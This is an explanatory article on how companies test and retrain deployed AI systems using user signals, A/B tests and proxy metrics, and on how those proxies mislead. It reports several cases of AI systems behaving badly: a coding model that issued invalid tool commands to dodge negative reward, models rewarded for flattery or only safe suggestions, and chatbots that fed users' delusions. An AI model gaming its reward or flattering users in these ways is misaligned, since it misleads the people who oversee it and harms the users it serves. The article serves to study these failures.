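# Improving deployed AI systems from user feedback, and the risks of optimising for clicks and reactions

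## How deployed AI systems are changed, measured and changed again

A deployed AI system is one already used by people outside the company that runs it, such as a search engine, social media feed, chatbot or coding assistant. The company keeps changing the system after release, often in a cycle. Engineers release a change to some users and measure what those users do. The company then keeps the change, drops it, or uses the recorded behaviour to train the next version.

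The measurements start from user signals, which are recorded actions that a company uses to infer what a user thought of an output. Explicit signals are deliberate ratings, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. Implicit signals come from ordinary behaviour, such as clicking on a search result, keeping a code suggestion or rewording a question and asking it again. Implicit signals require no extra effort from users, so companies can collect far more of them, but they are more ambiguous. A person who closes a chat after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up.

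Neither kind of signal records whether the user is better off. Companies therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for outcomes they can't measure directly or can't measure in time to act on. Web search engineers met this problem early. In 2013 Harry Shum, head of research and development at Microsoft's search engine Bing, wrote in his introduction to a post by his colleagues Craswell and Radlinski that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists. He added that once the machine learning behind a search engine is powerful enough, the choice of proxy strongly influences the results that users get.

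### One change to a chatbot

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and a product team proposes ending every answer with a suggested next question. Someone who asks how to repot a fern would get the instructions, then an offer to explain how often to water it. The team believes many people stop because they do not know what else to ask.

The team first checks a change offline, without live users. They run the current and the changed version on a stored set of prompts, and paid raters or another model compare the answers. This finds obvious faults, such as suggestions that repeat the question the user just asked.

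If the change survives, the team runs an A/B test. Software randomly assigns 1% of users to the changed version and another 1% to the current one, and each person keeps the same version on every visit. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance was probably caused by the change. Logs without random assignment can mislead badly. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give an example from Microsoft's Office 365 in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. Subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also tend to stay, so adding crashes would not reduce cancellations.

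Before the test starts, the team agrees on a deciding metric, which determines whether the change succeeds and is called the overall evaluation criterion in the technical literature. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say it should be able to change within the week or two of a typical test, and that the company should believe it drives its long-term aims. The chatbot team picks retention, here the share of users who are still active a week later. It adds two guardrail metrics, which the change need not improve but must not worsen: response time and the share of answers that get a thumbs-down.

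Two weeks later, the users with suggestions have sent 4% more messages per person, retention is up very slightly, and the guardrail metrics have stayed within their limits. Engagement, meaning how much people use a product, has clearly risen, but it is harder to say whether users benefited. The message count doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons for the increase. Some of the extra messages may come from people who learned something they would not have thought to ask. Others may come from answers that now leave a useful detail for the follow-up, so that the fern's owner needs two turns to learn what one used to provide.

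The team takes these figures to a launch review, and the company either extends the change to everyone or removes it. It can also withdraw a change after launch, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

After a launch, engineers search the logs of new conversations for the next thing to fix and build training data from them. If they train the next model on conversations in which users took up the suggested question, the take-up rate changes from a test result into a training target, and the model will produce more suggestions of the sort that people take up, whether or not they are worthwhile.

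### Selecting a version and training a model

A company can use signals to choose between finished versions, or to train the model, so that they shape how a version behaves. The chatbot team did both, and the difference between the two uses matters for nearly everything that can go wrong.

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, says it trains dozens of candidate models a month to predict a programmer's next edit. The team first runs each candidate on targeted test cases, and then engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use it in their daily work. The most promising candidates receive a small percentage of live requests, while the team tracks how often developers accept or hide a suggestion and how long the model takes to respond. Over one summer the team tested nearly thirty candidates and found none strong enough to replace the model it had released in May.

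A new version finally won its A/B test in November. Compared with the model then in use, its suggestions appeared 24.5% less often, the acceptance rate was 26.5% higher, and the rate at which developers hid suggestions was 25.6% lower. If the acceptance rate counts acceptances per suggestion shown, the total number of accepted suggestions fell by about 4.5% (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). A team that used that total as its deciding metric would have recorded a small loss from the same data, so the choice of proxy can decide the result of a test. GitHub had reason to prefer the rate, since developers had complained earlier in the year about too many suggestions.

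Training on signals usually means reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and an algorithm adjusts it to make the higher-scored ones more likely. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses this method to train Tab, a feature that suggests an edit whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions.

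Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe one round:

1. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from users' work with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and applies the adjustment.
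4. Engineers run the new version through a set of offline tests to catch regressions.
5. If the results are good, the company puts the new version in front of users.

A round takes about five hours, so a programmer could use several versions in one day. In Cursor's A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Those gains are some evidence of improvement, but both measures are implicit signals, like those used in training. Both the training and the tests could therefore miss a harm that doesn't affect what users keep or complain about.

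Most outputs get no reaction from users, which limits how far a company can train on reactions directly. The company can instead train a reward model to predict how an output would be rated, then use its scores to train another model. A chatbot company, for example, might collect several million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score answers that no user has seen. GitHub uses a similar method, in which a large reasoning model, called a grader, judges edit suggestions against set criteria. The grader can judge a suggestion without a record of the edit that the programmer went on to make, so the team can train on far more code. The team revises the criteria as it discovers new kinds of unhelpful suggestion.

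Whatever the source of the score, training may raise it in ways that do not serve the company's purpose in choosing it. Engineers call this reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by issuing an invalid command, and Jackson and colleagues found that it had begun to do so. They corrected the rule so that invalid commands counted against the model.

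Companies combine selection and training. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk at its World's Fair conference, describes an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, engineers use user feedback and A/B tests between versions to learn which behaviours are valuable, then turn these findings into harder training problems. The inner loop trains the model on those problems. Feedback and test results can therefore influence a model even when no individual click enters the training data.

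### From search and advertising to chatbots and coding agents

The routine developed in web search and advertising. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of text to the title. The suggestion stayed in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours, an alert flagged suspiciously high revenue. Such alerts usually indicate a bug, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that repeated tests confirmed a 12% increase, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming measures of user experience. They also warn against judging changes by revenue alone, because a company could raise it by covering the page with ads.

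By the end of the 2010s, Bing was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, and Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and most other large online services had also adopted the practice. Personalised home screens became heavily tested. In 2023, dozens of teams at Spotify were running over 250 experiments a year on its mobile home screen. By 2025, 58 teams were running 520 a year.

Chatbot companies adopted the A/B testing tools used by consumer internet companies and hired some of the people who had worked there. Vijaye Raji led consumer engineering at Meta for a decade before he founded Statsig, which sells an A/B testing platform. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced that OpenAI, already a customer, would buy the firm and put Raji in charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics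 startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO* cites Bloomberg as valuing the deal at $1.1 billion. By the end of that year, Statsig (2025) listed the chatbot company Character AI and the code-editor company Cursor as customers.

Google's published figures for its search engine come from Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* for 2016, a Google blog post for 2019, and Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* for 2023. Spotify gives a yearly rate for its whole service. The table includes only experiments on live users.

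| Service | Period | Live experiments | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 2016 | 9,800 | 1,653 launches | Search Engine Land |
| Google Search | 2019 | over 17,000 | about 3,600 launches | Google |
| Google Search | 2023 | 16,871 | 4,781 launches | Google |
| Bing | late 2010s | over 10,000 a year | not given | Kohavi, Tang and Xu |
| Spotify | about 2025 | over 10,000 a year | about 1,200 improvements a year | Spotify |

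Between 2019 and 2023, the number of live experiments at Google held steady while its launches rose by about a third. The ratio of launches to live experiments is not a success rate, because Google's reviewers weigh several kinds of test before approving a launch.

The public count of ChatGPT experiments is much rougher. In an undated testimonial for Statsig, OpenAI's head of data engineering mentions "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users". User numbers are better documented. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists OpenAI's published figures for weekly users: 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) likewise put the number above 1.2 billion in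 December. Google usually starts a live test with 0.1% of people, which at ChatGPT's size would be 1.2 million people a week.

### Why companies test on their users

The Bing headline was a good idea that its owners had ranked too low. Teams far more often make the opposite mistake and build things that do not help. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu. A table by Kohavi (2022) lists success rates of 15% for Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. Spotify's rate is about 12%.

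These percentages somewhat overstate how poor expert judgement is. Companies have already made the obvious improvements to a mature product, and Spotify argues that a team with a win rate above 30 or 40% is often testing changes it had already decided to ship. Even so, somebody thought each failed idea was worth building, and without a test many would have reached every user.

A large part of the tests' purpose is to stop bad changes. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that results in most products lean towards the negative, so the company tracks the share of experiments that count as "learning" as well as its win rate. According to InfoQ (2025), an experiment counts if it finds an improvement without regressions, detects a regression, or shows no effect in a test sensitive enough to have found one. About 64% of Spotify's experiments meet that standard.

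Offline checks are cheaper and expose nobody to a bad version, but they miss much of what real users do. Craswell and Radlinski give the example of someone who types "florida songs" into a search engine. The person may want songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. A trained rater can only guess which, but the person knows and shows it by clicking. The problem is harder with coding assistants. Jackson and colleagues point out that a company can build a faithful copy of the computer a coding model works on, but has no comparable copy of the person who directs the model and reacts to its mistakes.

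GitHub first trained its edit model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. Pull requests leave out the half-written lines and abandoned attempts that occur during editing. The resulting model tended not to change unfinished code and did worse than a general-purpose model with no special training. The team started again with recordings of volunteers editing code.

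Live behaviour can also fail to show differences in page quality. A searcher may find the answer on a page cluttered with pop-ups, and that click looks the same as a click on a better page. Craswell and Radlinski conclude that a search engine needs trained raters to judge page quality and live users to show intent. Google used both methods in 2023, running 719,326 search quality tests with outside raters and 16,871 live experiments.

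## Choosing the measure of success

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in a Bing experiment gave a group of users very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that judged the test by queries and revenue per user would have launched the bug.

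People who did not find what they wanted searched again, so the number of queries rose. The ads had not changed, but they were now more useful relative to the ordinary results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, where revenue goes up at first but customers go elsewhere over time.

### Splitting the number of queries

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues broke the monthly number of distinct queries into three factors:

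users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, each factor needs different treatment:

- The experiment fixes the number of users, because software assigns people to each version in set proportions. If the groups are not the expected size, there is probably a bug.
- Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often.
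- Queries per session should fall, provided that people finish what they came to do. Queries per task would be a better measure, but a search engine can't easily tell where one task ends and another begins. A fall can also mean that people gave up.

The total number of queries can rise when search results get worse, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 people each start 10 sessions a month and type 2 queries per session, which makes 20,000 queries. If their results then get worse, and they start only 9.6 sessions each but need 2.3 queries per session, the total rises to 22,080. Bing would record about 10% more queries, even though people were using it less often.

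Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its deciding metric. It still judged some changes by revenue, but only with a condition attached. Bing (2013) describes a test of extra site links that was meant to raise revenue per user without worsening the main engagement measures. The first version raised revenue but worsened engagement, probably because the links took up too much of the page. Engineers made room by showing fewer ads per query, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users.

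### Why sessions per user rarely moves

Few changes have a measurable effect on sessions per user. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), who worked on Bing's metrics, explain why in *Measuring Metrics*. If a person's need for web search stays about the same, extra sessions on Bing have to come from another search engine. Very few changes are good enough to make many people switch during a short test.

In one successful experiment, Bing blocked malicious software on users' computers that was inserting ads into its pages. The experiment involved 3.8 million affected people. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that all of Bing's key metrics improved, including sessions per user. Such results are so unusual that Kohavi and his colleagues would treat a 2% rise in sessions per user as a probable bug.

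Running the test for longer does not help much either. The uncertainty in a measured percentage change is roughly proportional to CV/√n, where n is the number of users and CV is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. A longer test includes more users, which normally reduces the uncertainty. But with sessions per user, the differences between light and heavy users grow faster than the average, which raises CV and cancels most of the gain. In the 2012 paper, CV/√n changed by less than 10% over 31 days. A team that wants a more precise answer has to put more users into the test each day.

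An apparent win can also be due to chance. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bing test that improved a satisfaction metric which very few experiments had improved. If the change had done nothing, a difference that large would have appeared about 3% of the time. The team repeated the test with twice the traffic and found no significant change. At other companies too, many experiments fail to move the main metric, which *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) attributes partly to the metric's low sensitivity.

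### Checking a deciding metric before relying on it

A company can choose a measure that moves more easily, but it then needs evidence that the movement means something. A deciding metric should meet four conditions:

1. It responds within the length of an experiment.
2. It moves in the right direction when engineers make the product worse on purpose.
3. A team can't easily raise it without helping users.
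4. It predicts the outcome that matters.

The technical literature calls the first condition sensitivity and the second directionality, as in *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018).

Bing checked its metrics against past experiments. Dmitriev and Wu describe a collection of these experiments that a panel of analysts had labelled good or bad for users. The panel chose the labels after talking to the people who ran the experiments and reading user studies and feedback. It could not assume that every launched change was good. Some teams had run experiments only to learn about users, and others had launched changes that users would never notice.

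The analysts then calculated each metric's label agreement, which is the share of experiments in the collection in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label. A metric that moved significantly in only 5 of 100 experiments would score at most 0.05, even if every movement matched the label. Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user had the lowest agreement and the click rate on ordinary web results had the highest. Bing's unpublished measures of search success scored higher still.

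Queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on ads agreed with the labels mainly when the metric fell, so the ranking bug was an extreme case of a pattern seen in many experiments. The labels aren't fully independent evidence, because the panel also looked at the existing metrics. The labelled experiments weren't a random sample either, and Dmitriev and Wu advise analysts to try a promising metric on randomly chosen experiments too.

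The same collection helped Bing improve its definitions. Time to click measures how long a person takes to click on a first result. Analysts compared it with time to long click, which counts a click only if the person then stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Time to long click had almost twice the sensitivity and three times the label agreement. Excluding clicks that led nowhere mattered far more than the exact cut-off, since changing it to 15 or 60 seconds made little difference in a collection of over 100 experiments.

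To test the second condition, engineers can make the product slightly worse and measure the effect. For two weeks, Bing delayed its server's response by 100 milliseconds for 10% of users and by 250 milliseconds for another 10%. Kohavi and colleagues report in the 2014 paper that the longer delay cut revenue by about 1.5% and the click-through rate by 0.25%. They also cite a Google test in which delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%.

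Searches per user fell when pages became slower, as a good metric should, but rose when the results became worse. A company that had tested only slower pages would have wrongly concluded that the metric was safe. Companies need to test a metric against several kinds of damage, especially those their teams might cause by accident.

The third condition rules out many measures of a single feature. A team can get more clicks on a box by making it bigger, but most of the extra clicks would otherwise have gone elsewhere on the page. In a test with over 10 million users, Bing removed some related searches from its right-hand column. People clicked on other things instead, and the share who clicked on nothing did not change significantly.

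Rates cause a different problem, because they can fall even when clicks rise. When a team at MSN, Microsoft's news site, moved a group of links higher up the home page, clicks on them rose by 74%, but the click-through rate fell by 40% because the number of times people saw the links rose by 200%. A team rewarded for that rate could improve it by moving the links back down. GitHub's acceptance rate has a similar weakness, since a model can raise it by making only the safest suggestions. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing a rate with the two numbers used to calculate it.

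Microsoft's Office Online team had difficulty meeting the fourth condition. It wanted to know whether a redesigned page led to more purchases, but could not easily connect the test to the billing system, so it counted clicks on the links that led to a purchase. Those clicks fell by 64%. The new page showed the price, so fewer people clicked, but those who did were much more likely to buy. The team had assumed that a fixed share of clicks would lead to purchases, and the redesign changed that share.

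Checking whether a measure is linked to retention takes longer, because lasting effects may appear only after the test is over. Three months after one bug at Bing, the affected groups of users had still not fully recovered.

Companies usually combine several measures because a single one rarely meets all four conditions. Most teams at Microsoft calculate hundreds of metrics for each experiment and use only a handful to decide. Some of the rest are guardrail metrics, and others help the team find out why the deciding metrics moved or whether the data are sound.

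### What the common signals can mean

The same checks apply to the signals that make up a metric, because each can rise for reasons unrelated to quality. The table separates harmless reasons, which leave users no worse off, from harmful ones, where the product has become worse for them.

| Signal | What it suggests | Harmless reason it may rise | Harmful reason it may rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | The result looked relevant | The company's software records clicks more reliably | Ordinary results got worse, so people clicked on ads |
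| Dwell time (time spent on a page after a click) | The page was useful | People left the page open while doing something else | Padding makes the answer hard to find |
| Thumbs-up | The user liked the answer | Answers arrive faster | The chatbot agrees with users' mistakes |
| Side-by-side choice | One answer was better | That version's answers appeared first more often | That version states guesses as facts |
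| Regenerated answer | The first answer failed | People want several drafts of a slogan | Answers have got worse |
| Conversation length | The chatbot was useful or enjoyable | People bring larger tasks | The chatbot keeps misunderstanding, or encourages an unhealthy attachment |
| Next-day return | The product was worth coming back to | A project lasts several days | Yesterday's answer did not work |

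The click row comes from a real case. Bing added code that slowed its results page slightly, and recorded clicks went up even though people were not clicking more. Kohavi and colleagues traced the increase to the way browsers report clicks. When a person leaves a page, some browsers cancel the message that would have recorded the click, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

Even deliberate ratings reflect more than the quality of an answer. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), users gave a health chatbot an average of 4.25 out of 5 for replies that took less than 10 seconds and 3.98 for those that took more than 30. Highly rated replies averaged 2,123 characters, against 1,275 for poorly rated ones. Ratings correlated only weakly with response time (−0.18) and length (0.07), but a company that trains on millions of ratings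 could still reward long answers. The same caution applies to other reactions, including the heart that Meta chose as a training signal.

People also favour whatever appears first, which biases comparisons. Craswell and Radlinski developed a way to correct for this in search. Their method mixes the results of two versions into one list and credits the version that ranked the clicked result higher. If version A ranked that result fourth and version B ranked it second, B might get two points. The method varies the mixture so that neither version gains from better positions overall. Each person compares the two versions directly, so the company gets an answer much faster than from an A/B test.

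### Why conversation length is ambiguous for an assistant

A search engine sends people to other websites, and a long click is fair evidence that they found something there. This evidence is missing when the answer appears on the results page. Someone who searches for the time in Rome can read it and leave without clicking, which search engineers call good abandonment. Dmitriev and Wu warn that a metric based on long clicks would count such a visit as a failure.

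Nearly every successful chatbot conversation ends with the user leaving, so a user who asks about a fern and leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. A conversation of twenty messages may be a pleasant lesson in plant care or a long struggle to get one usable instruction.

The team that tested suggested questions could start by working out how much of its 4% rise in messages came from people starting more conversations and how much from longer conversations, as Bing did with its queries. More conversations per person would be mildly encouraging, but the team has no general reason to count longer conversations as good or bad.

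Some long conversations are clearly harmful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. Some of them exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer.

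These are correlations in an unusual group of people. Someone already attached to a chatbot might both write romantic messages and keep talking, so we cannot conclude that the messages made the conversations longer. Even so, a team that chose length as its deciding metric could reward such conversations without intending to.

### Reading satisfaction from chatbot logs

Because counts are ambiguous, companies have begun to use models to judge satisfaction from the text of conversations, where the user's next message often contains a clue. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model scored coding conversations from 1 to 5, and human reviewers looked for thanks or complaints about errors in the following turn. The reviewers agreed with the model in over 87% of cases, but both were inferring satisfaction from the text, so this doesn't show how often the users would have agreed.

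Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, describe a system built for this purpose at the Alibaba unit that makes the Qwen models. They argue that ratings are too rare, conversation length too ambiguous and retention too slow to guide frequent changes. Their method has four steps:

1. Software searches unlabelled conversations for extreme cases, and a large model uses these to draft a scoring guide from 1 to 5.
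2. Human experts score 700 conversations with the guide.
3. A language model processes each conversation twice, once with a positive prompt and once with a negative one. The software subtracts one set of internal activations (the numbers that the model computes as it reads) from the other. Most of what relates to the topic cancels out, leaving a difference that relates to satisfaction.
4. A simple statistical model learns to turn that difference into the experts' score.

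Sun and colleagues measured how closely each method agreed with the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Their method reached 0.80. The same language model reached 0.62 when it simply wrote out a score, and the larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73. A smaller version of their system also reached 0.73, at about $4 per 100,000 conversations, compared with $124 for Qwen3-Max. At that price a company can score every conversation in an A/B test.

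The benefit to the tests was modest. When Sun and colleagues replaced an older yes-or-no measure of satisfaction with the new scores, the variance of their results fell by a further 4.5%. The number of users a test needs is proportional to the variance, so the company could detect the same effect with about 4.5% fewer users.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also work less well on single-turn conversations in which the user gives no feedback, such as the fern owner's. It may also miss faults that take careful reasoning to find, for example in code. Chatbot companies most need help with these cases.

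A score for a whole conversation can hide what went wrong, too. Under the scoring instructions, the model rates mixed conversations by how they ended, so several failed attempts followed by a working answer could still score well. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) instead judges individual answers, using feedback from the people who received them. It argues that a few turns often determine whether someone is satisfied, and that an overall score dilutes them.

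Feedback from the original user is better evidence of satisfaction than an expert's guess, but a satisfied user can still be wrong about the answer. For example, a user may thank a chatbot for praising a bad business plan. A company can check whether its satisfaction score rewards worse answers with a method similar to Bing's check of its metrics, by including answers it knows to be worse. It could pay testers to talk to one version that corrects their mistakes and another that agrees with them. If the second version gets the higher satisfaction score, the company should not use that score as its deciding metric without a separate measure of accuracy.

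## Testing a change on live users

Even with a well-chosen metric, a badly run test can mislead the team. The team should settle most of the design before any user sees the change, because people who choose the rules after looking at the data can find an apparent improvement in almost any test.

### Setting up the test

The team first chooses the unit of randomisation, which is what the software assigns to one version or the other, such as a user, a visit, a page or a single message. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* strongly recommends randomising by user. If the fern chatbot's software assigned each message separately, the same person would see suggested questions under some answers and not others, and the team couldn't tell whether the suggestions brought anyone back. To keep each person on one version, the software usually puts the user's ID through a formula that produces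 the same random-looking number every time.

The team then writes down its deciding metric, the smallest improvement worth having and a numerical limit for each guardrail metric. The whole confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data, should fall within that limit. For example, if the company can accept answers that arrive up to 2% more slowly, the interval for the slowdown should lie entirely below 2%. This rule is stricter than requiring "no significant worsening", which a small test can satisfy even when the change makes the metric worse.

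### How many users a test needs

A common rule gives the number of users or messages needed in each group:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

The variance measures how much individual users or messages differ from each other, and the difference is the smallest effect the team wants to detect. The 16 comes from the conventions that a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the change does nothing, and should detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. For an event with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is almost equal to p when the event is rare.

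Suppose 0.1% of the chatbot's answers get a thumbs-down, and the team wants to notice a 5% relative rise, from 0.100% to 0.105%:

n = 16 × 0.000999 / 0.00005² ≈ 6.4 million messages in each group

If the chatbot has 10 million users, a 1% group contains 100,000 people. If each person sends 20 messages over two weeks, the group will send 2 million messages, which is enough to reliably detect a rise in thumbs-downs of about 9%. A 5% rise could easily fail to trigger the team's guardrail.

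Serious harms are much rarer than thumbs-downs. If a harm befalls 1 user in 100,000 during the test, and the changed version raises that risk by 10%, the calculation becomes:

n = 16 × 0.00001 / 0.000001² = 160 million users in each group

Hardly any service has 320 million users to put in a test. ChatGPT does, but a 1% group would contain only about 12 million people. The company should expect about 120 cases in the control group (the users who keep the current version) and 132 in the group that gets the change. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 16 cases, so the extra 12 would not stand out. With groups of that size, the test could reliably detect only a rise of about 37% or more. At the 0.1% stage, the risk would have to more than double for the test to detect it reliably.

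The rule also implies that a test can reliably detect a 10% rise in a rare harm only after about 1,600 people in each group have suffered it. This assumes that the company records every case, but many harms leave no clear trace in the logs. A favourable A/B test therefore gives almost no information about rare harms.

Teams can often reduce the variance by predicting each user's behaviour from the weeks before the test and analysing only the differences from that prediction. This works well for message counts, because heavy users tend to stay heavy users, but it does little for rare harms, which past behaviour hardly predicts.

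### Widening the release

Once the test is running, the team checks that the groups have the intended sizes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of an assistant that can pass users to a human agent. At the 5% stage of the release, the test had 1,328 users in the control group and 1,346 in the treatment group. With equal random assignment, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 50, so a gap of 18 is unremarkable.

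Groups of 1,000,000 and 990,000 would be alarming, because chance typically produces a gap of only about 1,400 at that size. The changed version might be crashing before the software records a visit. The data would then leave out the users who had the worst experience, making the change look better than it is.

The release then widens in stages, so that a serious fault reaches few people. Early stages can reveal large effects but often can't confirm small ones. In the assistant's 5% stage, the share of responses that passed a user to a human on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered to do so fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of users who solved their problem without a human rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to +12. Fewer handovers could mean that the assistant solved more problems or that it had become harder to reach a person,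 and the 5% stage could not show which. At a later stage with more data, the gain in solved problems was smaller but measured much more precisely.

The team also needs stopping rules. It should choose in advance the date or sample size at which it will read the deciding metric, preferably after whole weeks, because weekday and weekend users differ. It should also set limits for ending the test immediately, for example if errors double. It should recommend a launch only if the deciding metric has improved and every guardrail metric is within its limit. If the interval is too wide to tell, the team needs a larger test.

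### Errors that produce false wins

The most tempting mistake is to check the results every day and stop as soon as they look good. With ten equally spaced checks, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. A typical sign is a result that becomes significant early and then fades as more data arrive. Teams that want to check early can use sequential testing, which sets a stricter threshold to account for repeated checks. Statsig, the testing firm that OpenAI bought, built sequential testing into its platform, according to Business News This Week's *Amplitude Appoints Statsig Founder to Board*.

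Some companies publicise very early results. The analytics company Amplitude used its AI agent Wave to personalise the suggestion cards on its homepage. After one day, users sent 160% more messages through the cards than the control group did, as Williams (2026) reports in *Amplitude says Wave agent can cut product-improvement time from about a month*. A one-day result doesn't account for differences between days of the week, and some people may have clicked only because the cards were new. The figure also leaves out typed messages. In a sample of 100 recorded sessions, 80 users typed their own question and only 12 chose a suggestion. If the new cards mostly replaced typing, the total number of messages may hardly have changed.

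Testing many metrics creates false wins too. If a team calculates 200 metrics for a change that does nothing, about 10 will differ significantly by chance. In a false win, one metric usually moves while closely related ones don't. The team should treat such a result as an idea for another test, not choose that metric to decide the current test after seeing the results.

Even a change that really works tends to look better than it is when it wins a test. Suppose a change raises retention by 1%, but the test is too small for a measured gain below 2% to be significant. The change can win only if chance at least doubles its measured effect. Some winners have no effect at all. If 100 of 1,000 ideas really work and every test detects a real improvement 80% of the time, the company gets 80 genuine wins and about 22 false ones. A sign of the problem is that the gains teams announce add up to far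 more than the product's overall improvement. Repeating a test on new users gives a fairer estimate.

Another error is to treat each message as if it came from a different person. One user's messages resemble each other, so 20 messages from one person carry less information than 20 from different people. If every user sends m messages and the correlation between them is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the required sample rises from 6.4 million messages to about 18.6 million. A team can find this error by repeatedly running tests in which both groups get the same version. If much more than 5% of these tests show a significant difference, the analysis probably overstates the amount of data.

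### When the groups affect each other

An A/B test assumes that the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. This assumption fails when both versions learn from the same data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a video feed changed to show more long videos. Both versions then train on data that includes those videos, so the control group's recommendations change too. Even so, *BAFF* (2026), which studies online advertising, calls it standard practice to train both versions on the full pooled logs.

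Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023), in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, measured how much a test can miss when it assigns users at random. Amazon's product search ranks an item partly by how often people who typed the same query clicked on it. New products have few clicks, so they rank low and get few chances to earn more. The tested change gave new products extra exposure to find the good ones. In the test that assigned users at random, purchases changed by −0.02%, which was not significant. Any good product that the changed version discovered soon rose in the control group's results too, so comparing the two groups could miss the benefit.

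In a separate test, the software instead assigned each query to a version, so everyone who searched for the same words got the same one. Purchases rose by 0.66%, and purchases of new products by 2.21%. Musgrave and colleagues point out that this design misses effects on a person's later searches, and that results vary more because a few queries account for much of the traffic.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of the same problem in a test that assigned whole countries to either the existing version or one that promoted recent content. Among the control countries, users engaged more with recent content in those where past viewing and reading had overlapped more with that of users in the changed countries. This is weaker evidence than Amazon's pair of randomised tests because it relies on comparisons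 before and after the change.

Sharing data between the versions in a test usually shrinks the measured difference, but it can also make the worse version win. For example, a company might test two versions of a music recommender, one that always plays the songs that have done best so far and one that sometimes tries unfamiliar songs. On its own, the first version may get stuck on mediocre songs. In a test with shared data, it can play the good songs the second version finds without having to play the ones that fail, so it looks better. If the company then launches it to everyone, the discoveries stop. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal can occur in a simplified model. The paper also proposes a check during the staged release. If overall results get worse as more users receive the apparent winner, it is probably the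 worse version.

Companies can limit interference in several ways, each with a cost:

- Train each version only on its own users' data. Both versions then have less to learn from, and the one with the smaller group may suffer more. Equal groups help, with everyone else left out of the comparison.
- Assign clusters of similar users together. This leaves fewer independent units, and some data still cross between clusters.
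- Split the items as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. Both groups then have less to choose from.
- Keep the shared data but give less weight to examples that the version being trained was unlikely to produce. The company has to estimate those probabilities.

A chatbot company faces the same problem if it trains both versions on pooled conversations during a test.

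### What differs with a language model

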